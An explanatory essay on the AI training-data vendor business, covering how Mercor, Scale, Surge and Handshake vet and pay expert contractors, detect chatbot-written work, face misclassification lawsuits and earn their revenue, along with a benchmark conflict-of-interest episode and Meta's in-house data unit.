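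Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI and later a co-author of the Mechanize essay on cheap tasks, admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Besiroglu also pointed to the separate set of problems as a safeguard, but bruce noted in a series of forum posts, *bruce's Shortform*, that this set didn't exist yet.

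Even when finished, a set of 50 problems can reveal only large differences. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on 50 of them. OpenAI would also receive the questions, though not the solutions, and some of its employees could try to solve them.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems. By September 2026 its GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. AI had also solved famous open problems by then, and those answers could not have been leaked. OpenAI's early score was still hard to trust, because the company had most of the answers and the public didn't know it. Mercor is more open about its interests, since it advertises its training data beside its rankings. But its conflict of interest will last longer, because it has a reason to keep selling tasks that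 resemble its tests, whereas OpenAI paid for FrontierMath as a test.

### Has anyone found bias?

No published study appears to have shown that a vendor's benchmark favours its customers. The closest is a simulation by Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. Maini worked for DatologyAI, which also sells data services. Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to represent the experts at two vendors. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and each set of answers was used to train a separate copy of a smaller model. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' answers to 805 new questions.

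GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 407 times, while Claude preferred that copy 314 times. Bansal and Maini conclude that each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers, GPT-4o by about 13% and Claude by about 11%. But both percentages come from the same difference of 93 verdicts, divided by different totals. The experiment shows that the judges disagreed in the direction one would expect from bias, but not how much each was biased. It also used models in place of people, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in Scale's actual rankings.

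Such bias should be weaker when the grader checks for a specific fact, such as the date in the café owner's lease, than when a person chooses the nicer answer. But a precise rubric can't correct for the advantage a lab gains by buying practice tasks. Bansal and Maini want companies that rank models to disclose their financial ties to the developers. With a list of who bought what, a researcher could check whether a vendor's customers do better on its tests than on other people's. Vendors rarely say which labs buy which datasets, so outsiders can't yet make that comparison.

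## How do vendors select, check and pay the people who do the work?

A lab rarely meets the people who write its training data or grade its models' answers. It relies on the vendor to make sure, for example, that the person who wrote a rubric on leases is a lawyer and did the work herself.

### From identity check to removal

Vendors start by checking applicants' identities. On Outlier, Scale's platform for chatbot work, people enter a name, address and phone number, confirm the number through a link, and supply an identity document and tax details. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people get around these checks. Outlier pays what is customary in each country, so a European account can earn far more than one from a poor country, and a black market in verified European accounts has grown up. When someone buys an account, the vendor hasn't checked the identity of the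 person doing the work, though that person may be capable.

A face scan before each session would make accounts harder to sell, but it could also get a vendor into legal trouble. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under European data-protection law. According to Hetzscholdt's *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026), noyb objects to Outlier's biometric checks, tracking by outside companies and the failure to answer workers' requests to see their data. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) describes the practices as spying in its headline.

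Applicants then take a test, as at Surge's DataAnnotation, or do an interview, as at Mercor. Many projects also require a few sample tasks, which a reviewer reads before the newcomer joins the live project.

During the work, the vendor can slip in items whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose a contractor sees 10 hidden items and must get at least 8 right. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, while someone who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, the chances are 96% and 5%. The longer test catches more weak workers, but the vendor pays for twice as many answers that aren't part of the data it delivers to the customer. Hidden items are also impractical for long tasks, since few vendors would pay for a rubric that takes ten hours to write just to test its author.

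For long tasks, vendors rely on a second contractor to correct the work or send it back. A senior professional may then audit a random sample. If the auditor reads 50 rubrics from a delivery of 10,000 and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean nearly 600 faulty rubrics.

As a last control, vendors can remove workers. Scale kept spreadsheets that marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", next to their personal email addresses, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". A contractor with a bad rating may have no way to contest it. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by lawyers who are suing Scale and Surge, describes workers who couldn't appeal the decisions of an automated system that controlled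 their income.

Controls like these have failed badly at least once. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale project to train Google's AI that was meant to use experts in each field. For 11 months in 2023 and 2024, contractors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot. Many of them still got paid, according to Futurism's summary of the report.

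### What agreement between graders can show

When no correct answer exists in advance, a vendor can have two people grade the same work and see how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading because two people who mark most answers as good will often agree by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

Suppose two graders each judge 100 answers, with these results:

| | Second grader: good | Second grader: bad |
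|---|---|---|
| First grader: good | 60 | 10 |
| First grader: bad | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers, and each calls 70 of them good. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would have said "good" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "bad" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would have agreed on 58%. With po for the observed agreement and pe for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

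A kappa of 1 means graders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. These graders' agreement was about halfway between the two.

If each grader instead calls 90 answers good and they still agree on 80, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to −0.11. A vendor could truthfully advertise 80% agreement even though the two graders never agree that an answer is bad. A buyer should therefore ask for kappa or the full table.

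Graders can have a high kappa and still be wrong. The workers who labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love might have agreed perfectly. So vendors also need some items with known answers, or an expert who can overrule both graders.

Some disagreement between graders is worth keeping. If two lawyers disagree about whether the café owner can give notice while she owes rent, one of them has misread the lease, and a third lawyer should settle it. If they disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, both may be right. Vendors can distinguish the two cases by clarifying the instructions, showing each grader the other's reasons and asking again. Disagreements caused by carelessness or vague instructions should mostly disappear, while differences of taste should remain.

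A vendor that reports only the majority's choice also distorts the lab's training. Suppose 60% of graders prefer the blunt answer. A reward model trained on all their verdicts with the Bradley-Terry formula learns to score the blunt answer about 0.4 points higher. If the vendor reports only that the blunt answer won, training keeps widening that gap, and the lab's model learns to be blunt with everyone.

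### Contractors who hand in a chatbot's work

Contractors who are paid to write have an incentive to let a chatbot do the writing. If they do, the lab pays human rates for another model's output, gets that model's mistakes, and may unknowingly breach the other developer's licence.

The first measurements of how many workers use language models come from anonymous crowds. In June 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) combined keystroke records with a text classifier and estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model to summarise an abstract. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 people given a similar task on Prolific had used one.

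More recent results differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's low figure may not mean that its workers have become more honest since 2023, because a short survey gives people less reason to use a chatbot than a medical abstract does. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) classified about 31% of responses in studies after 2022 as AI-generated, but it used language models as detectors, which also make mistakes.

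None of these studies covers platforms for experts, such as Mercor's. The gibberish in Bulba Experts suggests that calling people experts doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Ordinary review can make the problem worse by favouring chatbot-written work. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier labelled as model-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, against 31% for the human ones, so a reviewer comparing them would have favoured the chatbot's work. But the model-written summaries were much more alike, so a lab that collected thousands of them would get far less variety than it paid for.

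Behaviour is a better clue to chatbot use than writing style. Xu and Malkin looked mainly for people who copied the survey's text and then pasted in text from elsewhere. They also asked odd questions, such as what shape a red ball is. About 80% of the suspected chatbot users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said it was round or a circle. Looking for fast responses didn't help, because the suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six.

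When two researchers judged the answers by eye, 80% of the participants they suspected had also been flagged by the other checks. This shows only that the methods agree, because nobody knows who used a chatbot. Asking people directly is unreliable. Every Prolific participant in Xu and Malkin's study denied using AI, and in the 2023 experiments only 11 of the 31 people with strong evidence against them admitted it.

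A detector's usefulness also depends on how many contractors cheat. Suppose a detector flags 80% of contractors who submit model-written answers and 5% of those who don't. If 80 of 1,000 contractors cheat, it flags 64 of them and 46 honest people, so 42% of the people flagged are innocent. If 800 cheat, it flags 640 of them and only 10 honest people. A vendor that has already screened its contractors well should therefore be more careful about removing people because a detector flagged them.

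Preventive measures can reduce chatbot use, but they can also lower the quality of the work. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues told some of them not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy. The estimated share of model-written summaries fell from 28% to 16%. But among summaries that seemed human, those from people who had been told not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords. Xu and Malkin detected no chatbot use among Prolific participants whom they had simply asked to avoid it, whereas disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data.

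Many buyers don't check answers very carefully. In the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen answers written by AI models. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors. More than half excluded the suspect answers, but about one in seven kept at least some without marking them.

### The buyer's own test

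A file can pass every check and still not improve the model. A lab can test whether the data helps by doing a small training run with it and another without it.

The lab trains two copies of the same small model with identical settings. One copy gets a standard training set. The other gets the same set, except that 500 of the vendor's new lease rubrics replace 500 older tasks. Replacing tasks instead of adding them keeps the amount of training equal, so any improvement can't come from extra training. The lab then tests both copies on lease questions that neither has seen, and on other subjects to check whether the new data has made the model worse at them.

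Small differences in score can be luck. If the copies answer 60% and 64% of 500 test questions correctly, the 4-point gap is weak evidence, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about 3 points. With 5,000 questions, chance typically produces a gap of about 1 point, so a 4-point lead is convincing. The lab should also repeat both training runs, since two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

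The same method can compare vendors, or show whether one group of contractors is lowering the overall quality of the data. It can't guarantee that the data will help a much larger model, which may already have the skill. It also takes time, which is one reason projects pause after the first batch.

### What the work pays

Hourly rates vary more than tenfold, even within one profession:

| Work | Hourly pay |
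|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance at Volga Partners | $24 |
| Chatbot training at Scale's Outlier | $25 to $40 |
| Work at Surge's DataAnnotation | about $30 |
| Copywriting at Mercor | from $45 |
| Average at Mercor | $85 |
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge | $300 |
| Civil rights law, highest advertised rate | $400 |

The figures for professionals at Volga and Surge are typical advertised rates found by AITraining.jobs in December 2026. The Outlier range is what Scale promised recruits, according to a lawsuit described in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). *Feeding the machine* gives the DataAnnotation rate. The copywriting rate comes from the advertisement Katya answered, and Mercor's average is from October 2025.

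A few people earn even more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. Mercor's contractors average about $130 a day, which is roughly an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour. Some surely work full days while others wait for a project.

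Unpaid time lowers the real rate further. If someone spends three hours on unpaid training and two hours waiting for tasks, then works ten hours at $30 an hour, they earn $300 for 15 hours, or $20 an hour. Contractors told Business Insider that Scale had cut pay, required lengthy unpaid onboarding for new projects and had less work available. The article, *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, is based on internal messages and interviews with only five current and former contractors, so it can't show how common these problems were.

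Rates can also fall from one project to the next. Mercor ended its 5,000-person project for Meta, code-named Musen, and offered contractors another that paid 24% less, according to AI Productivity. Mercor said the new project had "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours a week. A contractor would have needed to work about 32% more hours to earn the same amount.

### Short notice, monitoring and flexibility

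Katya was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat when Mercor cancelled her first project. A few days later the company offered her another, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users. The email arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call began 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep, she told Dzieza for a feature that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 later published in translation.

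Vendors also monitor people while they work. Katya had to install monitoring software before starting at Mercor. Such software can detect when someone pastes from a chatbot and helps a vendor check the hours it pays for, but it also records things a contractor may not want to share. Contractors suing Mercor say the company monitored their computers and passed the data to its customers, according to Law in Action. Others have sued over a March 2026 breach that allegedly exposed their personal information, HR Dive reports.

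*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes American data workers facing low wages, unpaid training, unclear standards and sudden loss of access to work. A union has an interest in finding such problems, but the report also includes workers who value the work's flexibility and accessibility, which makes it more credible.

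How much people like that flexibility probably depends on what other income they have. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who do this in the evenings. When a project disappeared, Katya had to work out again how to pay her rent, while an employed accountant would only be inconvenienced.

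Many of these workers know what they are helping to build. Katie Williams, a 30-year-old video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, told The Wall Street Journal, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday." Futurism, which quotes the interview, also mentions Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who took work with Mercor after losing a job in 2024.

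### The lawsuits over contractor status and pay

Unlike independent contractors, employees in California have a right to the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of business expenses. Several lawsuits are therefore about whether people who train AI are really contractors.

Steve McKinney, who had worked for Outlier, sued Scale, several of its executives and the staffing firm HireArt in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. McKinney said that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when a task ran past its time limit and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice.

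California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can meet all three parts of the ABC test. It must prove that the worker (A) is free of its control, (B) does work outside its usual business and (C) has an independent trade of the same kind. Part B looks especially hard for a training-data vendor to prove, since producing data is its business. Part C might be easier to prove for a lawyer with her own practice than for someone who rates chatbot answers all day.

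No court decided whether Scale met the test. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The settlement covers people who did this work for Scale, its affiliate Smart Ecosystem or HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. If 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $1,250 before lawyers' fees. The total is about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue, so the settlement alone is unlikely to change how the company operates.

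Other workers sued Scale soon after McKinney did. Amber Rogowicz sued on 3 January 2025, claiming that the pay worked out to $15 an hour when California's minimum was $16, according to TechCrunch's *Scale AI hit by its second employee wage lawsuit*. Another group said that Outlier had them write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without proper psychological protection. In May 2025 a worker named Agape sued Scale and HireArt, alleging that they didn't pay for meetings and calls away from the computer. The US Labor Department dropped its investigation of Scale the same day, Gazetteer SF reported.

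Surge faces similar claims in a proposed class action filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 20 May 2025. The suit alleges that Surge misclassified its annotators and so gained a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The claims also cover unpaid training, minimum wages, overtime and breaks. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, doesn't give an outcome or Surge's answer on its page.

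The case against Mercor, *White v. Mercor.io Corporation*, is newer. It was filed in federal court in the Northern District of Texas on 8 May 2026 and alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). No ruling on that request appears to be public.

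In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Workers often have to bring separate claims, and few people would do that over a few hundred dollars. The judge's ruling on arbitration could therefore matter more to Mercor than the dispute over whether its workers are employees.

### Does higher pay produce better data?

Most of what vendors say about selection, checking and pay favours themselves. Surge has paid better than Scale and says its data is better. Foody calls both of them legacy crowdsourcing companies in an age of highly paid experts. Lord says Handshake's rivals spend thousands of dollars on recruiters to find physicists who are already on Handshake. Surge, Foody and Lord all say that Scale had quality problems even before Meta bought its stake, and Inc.'s documents support them. But the documents show that Scale failed to select and check people, and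 don't show how pay affected quality.

The best evidence that pay isn't enough comes from Xu and Malkin, although they weren't studying pay. They offered $1.25 ($15 an hour) for the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and accepted only people with approval rates above 98%. Yet the share of participants they flagged was about ten times as large on Mechanical Turk. Pay can't explain the difference, which probably came from who was on each site and how well the site checked them.

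Higher pay can still matter for skilled work, since a good tax lawyer can find better-paid work than writing rubrics for $24 an hour. It may also persuade people to stay long enough to learn a customer's standards. But higher pay also attracts cheats. Outlier's European accounts are worth stealing or buying because they pay more, so a vendor that raises its rates also has to improve its checks.

A vendor could test the claim by offering the same rubric work to randomly chosen lawyers at either $50 or $100 an hour. Auditors would grade the work without knowing the rate, and a lab would train one copy of a model on the work done at each rate. No vendor appears to have published such a test, though any of the large ones could afford to run it.

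## How do the vendors make money, and how secure is it?

Most of the large vendors make money by charging labs more for an hour of work than they pay the contractor. Suppose a lab pays Mercor $127 an hour for a tax accountant and Mercor pays her $85. Mercor's gross revenue is $127, and its net revenue, which is what it keeps after paying her, is $42. That is a gross margin of 33% (42/127). Mercor still has to cover staff, software and offices from the $42 before it makes a profit.

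If she works 100 hours in June, she brings in $12,700 of gross revenue. Annualising multiplies this by twelve, so Mercor could add $152,400 to its annualised revenue even if the project ended on 1 July. In spring 2025, when Mercor's annualised revenue had just reached $100 million, The Information warned against judging AI startups' revenue the way people used to judge business-software companies' revenue. Software customers usually pay for subscriptions that they renew each year, whereas a lab can stop a data project overnight.

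### Mercor's revenue and its $20 billion valuation

Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. This was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that contractors get about two-thirds of the revenue and that Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

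Foody said in July that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, or about $167 million for the month. If so, the other five months of the half-year brought in $447 million, an average of $89 million each, or $1.07 billion annualised. Mercor had started the year at about $1 billion annualised, so most of the growth seems to have come at the end of the half-year. June may have been the start of a lasting rise or a month with a few unusually big orders. Mercor says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, which is consistent with June revenue on that scale, though both figures come from the company.

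Mercor told investors to expect $2.8 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. If monthly revenue rose steadily from June to that level, actual revenue for the year would be about $1.85 billion. When Mercor announced its latest funding in November, it gave no figure newer than the one for June, which Riley was still citing.

That funding round valued Mercor at $20 billion, which is ten times June's annualised gross revenue. But at a 33% margin Mercor keeps only $660 million of the $2 billion, and $20 billion is about thirty times that. Investors have nevertheless become less generous:

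| Funding round | Valuation | Annualised gross revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $2 billion | $75 million (February) | 27 |
| October 2025 | $10 billion | $500 million (September) | 20 |
| November 2026 | $20 billion | $2 billion (June) | 10 |

The October ratio may be too high. The investment blogger selinasstack, in *Mercor*, estimated annualized revenue that month at about $840 million, which would make the ratio 12. The blogger based this on the $1.5 million a day that Mercor then paid contractors and assumed that Mercor kept 35% of what customers paid.

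selinasstack compares Mercor with outsourcing companies, which investors value at about 14 times the profit they expect over the next year. Companies that rely more on technology can be worth twice as much as their older rivals. At 28 times profit, a $20 billion company needs to earn about $714 million a year. This is more than the entire $660 million that Mercor would keep at June's pace, before it paid any staff. Mercor also spends three times as much on inference, the cost of running AI models, as on employees' salaries, according to Foody.

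The valuation looks more reasonable if Mercor's forecasts come true. Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. A 46% margin on $2.8 billion of revenue would leave $1.29 billion in gross profit, and Mercor could earn $714 million if its other costs took no more than 45% of that. It made a $6 million profit in the first half of 2025, according to AllMind. It is unclear how much new money Mercor has to spend, because part of the $750 million it raised went to employees who sold their shares.

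### Handshake's two businesses

In April 2026, The Information reported that Handshake's training-data business had reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue. Handshake kept about $300 million of this after paying contractors, according to a summary of the report in Augment's *Handshake*. That is around 30%, close to Mercor's margin.

Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026) gives a much higher net figure for the same month, about $450 million, probably because it includes Handshake's original recruiting business. That business earns about $150 million a year and doesn't have to pass most of its revenue on to contractors. Adding the $150 million to the other net figure of $300 million gives $450 million, and adding it to the gross figure of nearly $1 billion gives Sacra's gross figure of $1.1 billion.

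Handshake's growth may have slowed since then, because Lord still put its annualised training-data revenue at about $1 billion in August. Investors last valued the company in 2022, at $3.5 billion, three years before it began selling training data itself. At Mercor's valuation of thirty times net revenue, the training-data business would be worth about $9 billion.

### Why the biggest seller may not earn the most

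A vendor's margin depends on whether it can sell the same work more than once. Suppose five labs each want a set of lease rubrics that costs $1 million in lawyers' time to write. One vendor writes a new set for each lab and charges $1.5 million per set, for a 33% margin. A second vendor writes one set and licenses it to all five labs for $500,000 each, for a 60% margin.

| | Five custom sets | One set, five licences |
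|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Lawyers' pay | $5 million | $1 million |
| Left for the vendor | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Share left | 33% | 60% |

The first vendor has three times the second's revenue but keeps only two-thirds more money. Labs pay a third as much for the second vendor's finished set. The second vendor takes a bigger risk, because it pays the lawyers before it knows how many labs will buy. It loses $500,000 if it sells one licence and breaks even if it sells two.

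Software costs almost nothing to copy, so most of what each new customer pays is profit. But the vendor first has to pay programmers to write it, and Snorkel earned little from software before it began selling data.

A company that builds RL environments can sell one elaborate copy of Slack to several labs and keep adding tasks to it. But if it makes cheap website copies and writes new tasks for each customer, its costs are close to those of a vendor that sells hours of labor.

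| What the vendor sells | Main cost | Cost of another sale | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Contractors' pay | As high as for the first | Labs demand lower prices |
| Finished datasets | Experts' pay, before any sale | Very low | Too few buyers |
| Software | Programmers' salaries | Very low | Free or in-house tools |
| RL environments | Programmers and task writers | Low, unless it needs new tasks | Models outgrow them |

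A ranking by gross revenue puts the companies that employ the most contractors near the top. Accounting rules can also give the same work different revenue figures. A vendor that is responsible for the work normally counts the customer's whole payment as revenue, while an agent that just introduces a contractor to the lab counts only its fee. If Mercor worked as an agent in the opening example, its revenue would fall from $127 to $42 an hour, but its profit would stay the same.

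Investors seem to value quite different businesses at similar multiples of revenue. Snorkel's latest valuation is about nine times its annualised revenue and Prime Intellect's is about ten times, while Fleet was seeking a little over twelve. These companies probably keep very different fractions of their revenue, so an investor would learn more from net revenue.

Even gross margins are hard to compare. An environment builder can report a high margin while spending most of its revenue on engineers if it counts them as research staff rather than as a cost of sales. Appen's margin for the first half of 2026 is 55% or 37%, depending on whether the employees who work on customers' projects count as a cost of sales.

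Vendors of hourly work have low margins, but they are safer when orders fall, largely because their contractors lose their income first. If such a vendor has $100 million in revenue and loses half its orders, it also stops paying half its contractors, so what it has left for other costs falls from $33 million to $16.5 million. An environment builder with the same revenue and $60 million in salaries would go from a $40 million surplus to a $10 million loss, unless it dismissed its engineers.

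### Few customers with a lot of power

In the first half of 2026, Mercor got $559 million, about 91% of its revenue, from makers of foundation models. It has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and hadn't resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Mercor still had its best month in June, so it could replace at least one large customer.

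Customers this large can push prices down. If a lab pays $100 for work that costs Mercor $67 and negotiates a 10% discount, Mercor's share falls by about 30%, from $33 to $23, unless it cuts contractors' pay.

selinasstack offers a comparison from other marketplaces. Uber keeps about 27% of what passengers pay, while Instacart, which delivers groceries from a relatively small number of chains, keeps about 10% of each order. Mercor depends on a small number of companies too, though they are its buyers and not its suppliers. Outsourcing firms have gross margins of about 34%, close to Mercor's, but they have many more customers. Both labs and experts also use several vendors at once, and new ones keep arriving. Uber, for example, opened a training-data business in June 2025.

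This makes Mercor's forecast of a 56% margin look ambitious. At a 33% margin, contractors get 67 cents of each dollar a lab pays, and at 56% they would get 44 cents. Mercor could raise its margin by selling more finished datasets and environments, or by paying people less for the same work. Cutting pay is risky as long as the best experts can join a rival in an afternoon.

### Meta's engineers make training data

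A lab that doesn't want to pay a vendor's margin can employ people directly, as Cohere has done since 2023. OpenAI is also building up its own data team. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained about bought environments, which is a good reason to build them in-house, but the lab would then have to manage the experts and control quality itself.

Meta tried the in-house approach in 2026. In March it set up a unit, Applied AI, with one team to build tools and another to carry out tasks, make data and test models, according to the founding memo quoted in eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models*. From April it moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into the unit. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reports that most learned of the move from a surprise email and had to either join the unit or leave the company.

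The software engineers Meta assigned to make training data wrote coding problems and the tests for them, and graded code written by AI. The forecaster ddp261, in *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI*, estimates that there were 4,500 to 5,000 of them, about a fifth of Meta's software engineers. Orosz, in *The Pulse*, puts the share at 20 to 30%. These numbers are uncertain because, as ddp261 points out, they come from a few outlets that relied mostly on anonymous employees, and Meta hasn't published its own.

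If everyone in Meta's unit had spent 40 hours a week making data, they would have worked 260,000 hours a week in total. Mercor's payments of $4 million a day would buy about 330,000 hours a week at its average rate of $85 an hour. Meta alone could therefore have assigned nearly four-fifths as much labour to making data as Mercor, one of the largest vendors, supplies to all its customers.

In leaked audio, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly argued that Meta's engineers were significantly more intelligent than outside contractors. The engineers were also far more expensive, and many hated the work. One called the unit "literally the gulag", according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Literally the Gulag'*. Meta had begun recording American employees' clicks and keystrokes as training data, and more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against it. In response, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30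 minutes.

In late June Meta told the engineers that they could choose whether to stay in the unit. By then many were looking for other jobs. Orosz spoke to seven senior engineers who had resigned and were then offered $400,000 to more than $1 million in shares, spread over three years, to stay. The smallest of these grants comes to about $67 an hour on top of an engineer's normal pay, assuming 2,000 working hours a year, while Mercor's average contractor costs $85 an hour in total.

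Orosz credits the reorganisation with helping Meta release Muse Spark, a model that ranked seventh in one comparison. Outsiders can't tell how much the engineers' data contributed. The unit still existed in September, when Meta asked some of its members to become managers again, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026). ddp261 had predicted that the unit would shrink to about 4,600 people by the end of the year.

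Meta has plenty of computing power and still wanted thousands of skilled people to write tasks, which supports the vendors' case. But a lab doesn't need a vendor to find these people if it already employs them, so coding is the vendors' most vulnerable subject. Meta couldn't have drafted 6,500 tax accountants or petroleum engineers from its own staff. Vendors' contractors also choose this work, unlike employees who are drafted into it.

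### Will automatic graders replace people?

Automatic graders have already taken over some of the work. A language model can now cheaply do what many of the raters who compared chatbot answers used to do. selinasstack cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. It reportedly needed only a limited number of human examples, and the model produced the rest.

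Automatic grading has also created demand for other human work, such as writing rubrics, which became a large business because models could apply them in place of people. If a lab has 10,000 tasks and its model attempts each one 64 times, it has 640,000 answers to grade. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 107,000 hours, which would cost roughly $9 million at $85 an hour. Few labs would pay that for a single round of training. With a model as the grader, the lab pays lawyers only to write the tasks and rubrics and to check a sample of the grades.

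The same thing could happen to rubric writing, since Meta used a few thousand of Surge's examples to train a model to write rubrics. If it does, a vendor would sell the first few thousand rubrics in a field and then lose most of the later orders. Mercor says experts will remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law. It has an interest in saying so, but its purchase of Deeptune suggests that it also wants to own some of the software that could reduce the need for experts.

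The State of AI and ddp261 both argue that synthetic data works less well at the frontier, because a model that has to surpass existing systems needs examples those systems can't produce. Their argument is more convincing for law than for programming. When a program can check the answer, a model can find and learn from solutions that no person has written. Someone still has to choose problems worth solving, though that may take far less time than writing the answers.

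### Do harder tasks mean bigger orders?

Orders rose quickly in the first half of 2026, which is the best evidence against an early collapse. Mercor's annualised revenue doubled between January and June, while graders improved and Meta moved thousands of its own employees into data work. Handshake's nearly doubled between January and April. Labs were still finding new things to buy faster than they were replacing vendors.

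The usual explanation is that better models need harder tasks, and harder tasks take experts longer to write. Suppose a rubric that takes a lawyer 10 hours today takes 40 hours in two years, because models by then handle the ordinary cases. At $85 an hour, the lawyer's pay per rubric rises from $850 to $3,400. A lab that still wanted 1,000 rubrics would spend four times as much.

But if the lab thinks the remaining mistakes are too rare to matter, it might order 100 instead of 1,000 and cut its spending by 60%. This seems to have happened to the linguist in Dzieza's article, whose project ended soon after the model became hard to defeat. Total spending can keep growing only if labs find new fields or more ambitious kinds of work faster than they finish with the old ones. So far they have, but the record is short. Appen's revenue also grew for years before its big customers changed what they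 wanted. By selinasstack's figures, its market value has fallen from about $4.5 billion at its 2020 peak to roughly $140 million.

### Selling to businesses

Mercor plans to depend less on the labs that make foundation models. It forecasts that AI startups and large companies will together provide more of its revenue than the labs by 2028, and that the labs' share will fall below a third by 2030.

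This would require very fast growth. If June's $2 billion had the same mix of customers as the rest of the half-year, about $1.82 billion came from model makers and $180 million from everyone else. For the model makers' share to fall to a third while their spending stayed the same, revenue from other customers would have to reach $3.64 billion. That is about 20 times as much, or slightly more than doubling every year for four years. The forecast could also come true if model makers cut their orders. If they halved their spending, other customers would need to provide only $1.82 billion.

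Foody argues that a company can start with a capable open model, whose weights anyone can download, and train it on the company's own work for a fraction of what a frontier lab spends. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in Mercor's latest round, told Riley that labs have been the main buyers so far and that this will change as open models become good enough for businesses to build on. Mercor has opened offices in New York and London to be closer to business customers.

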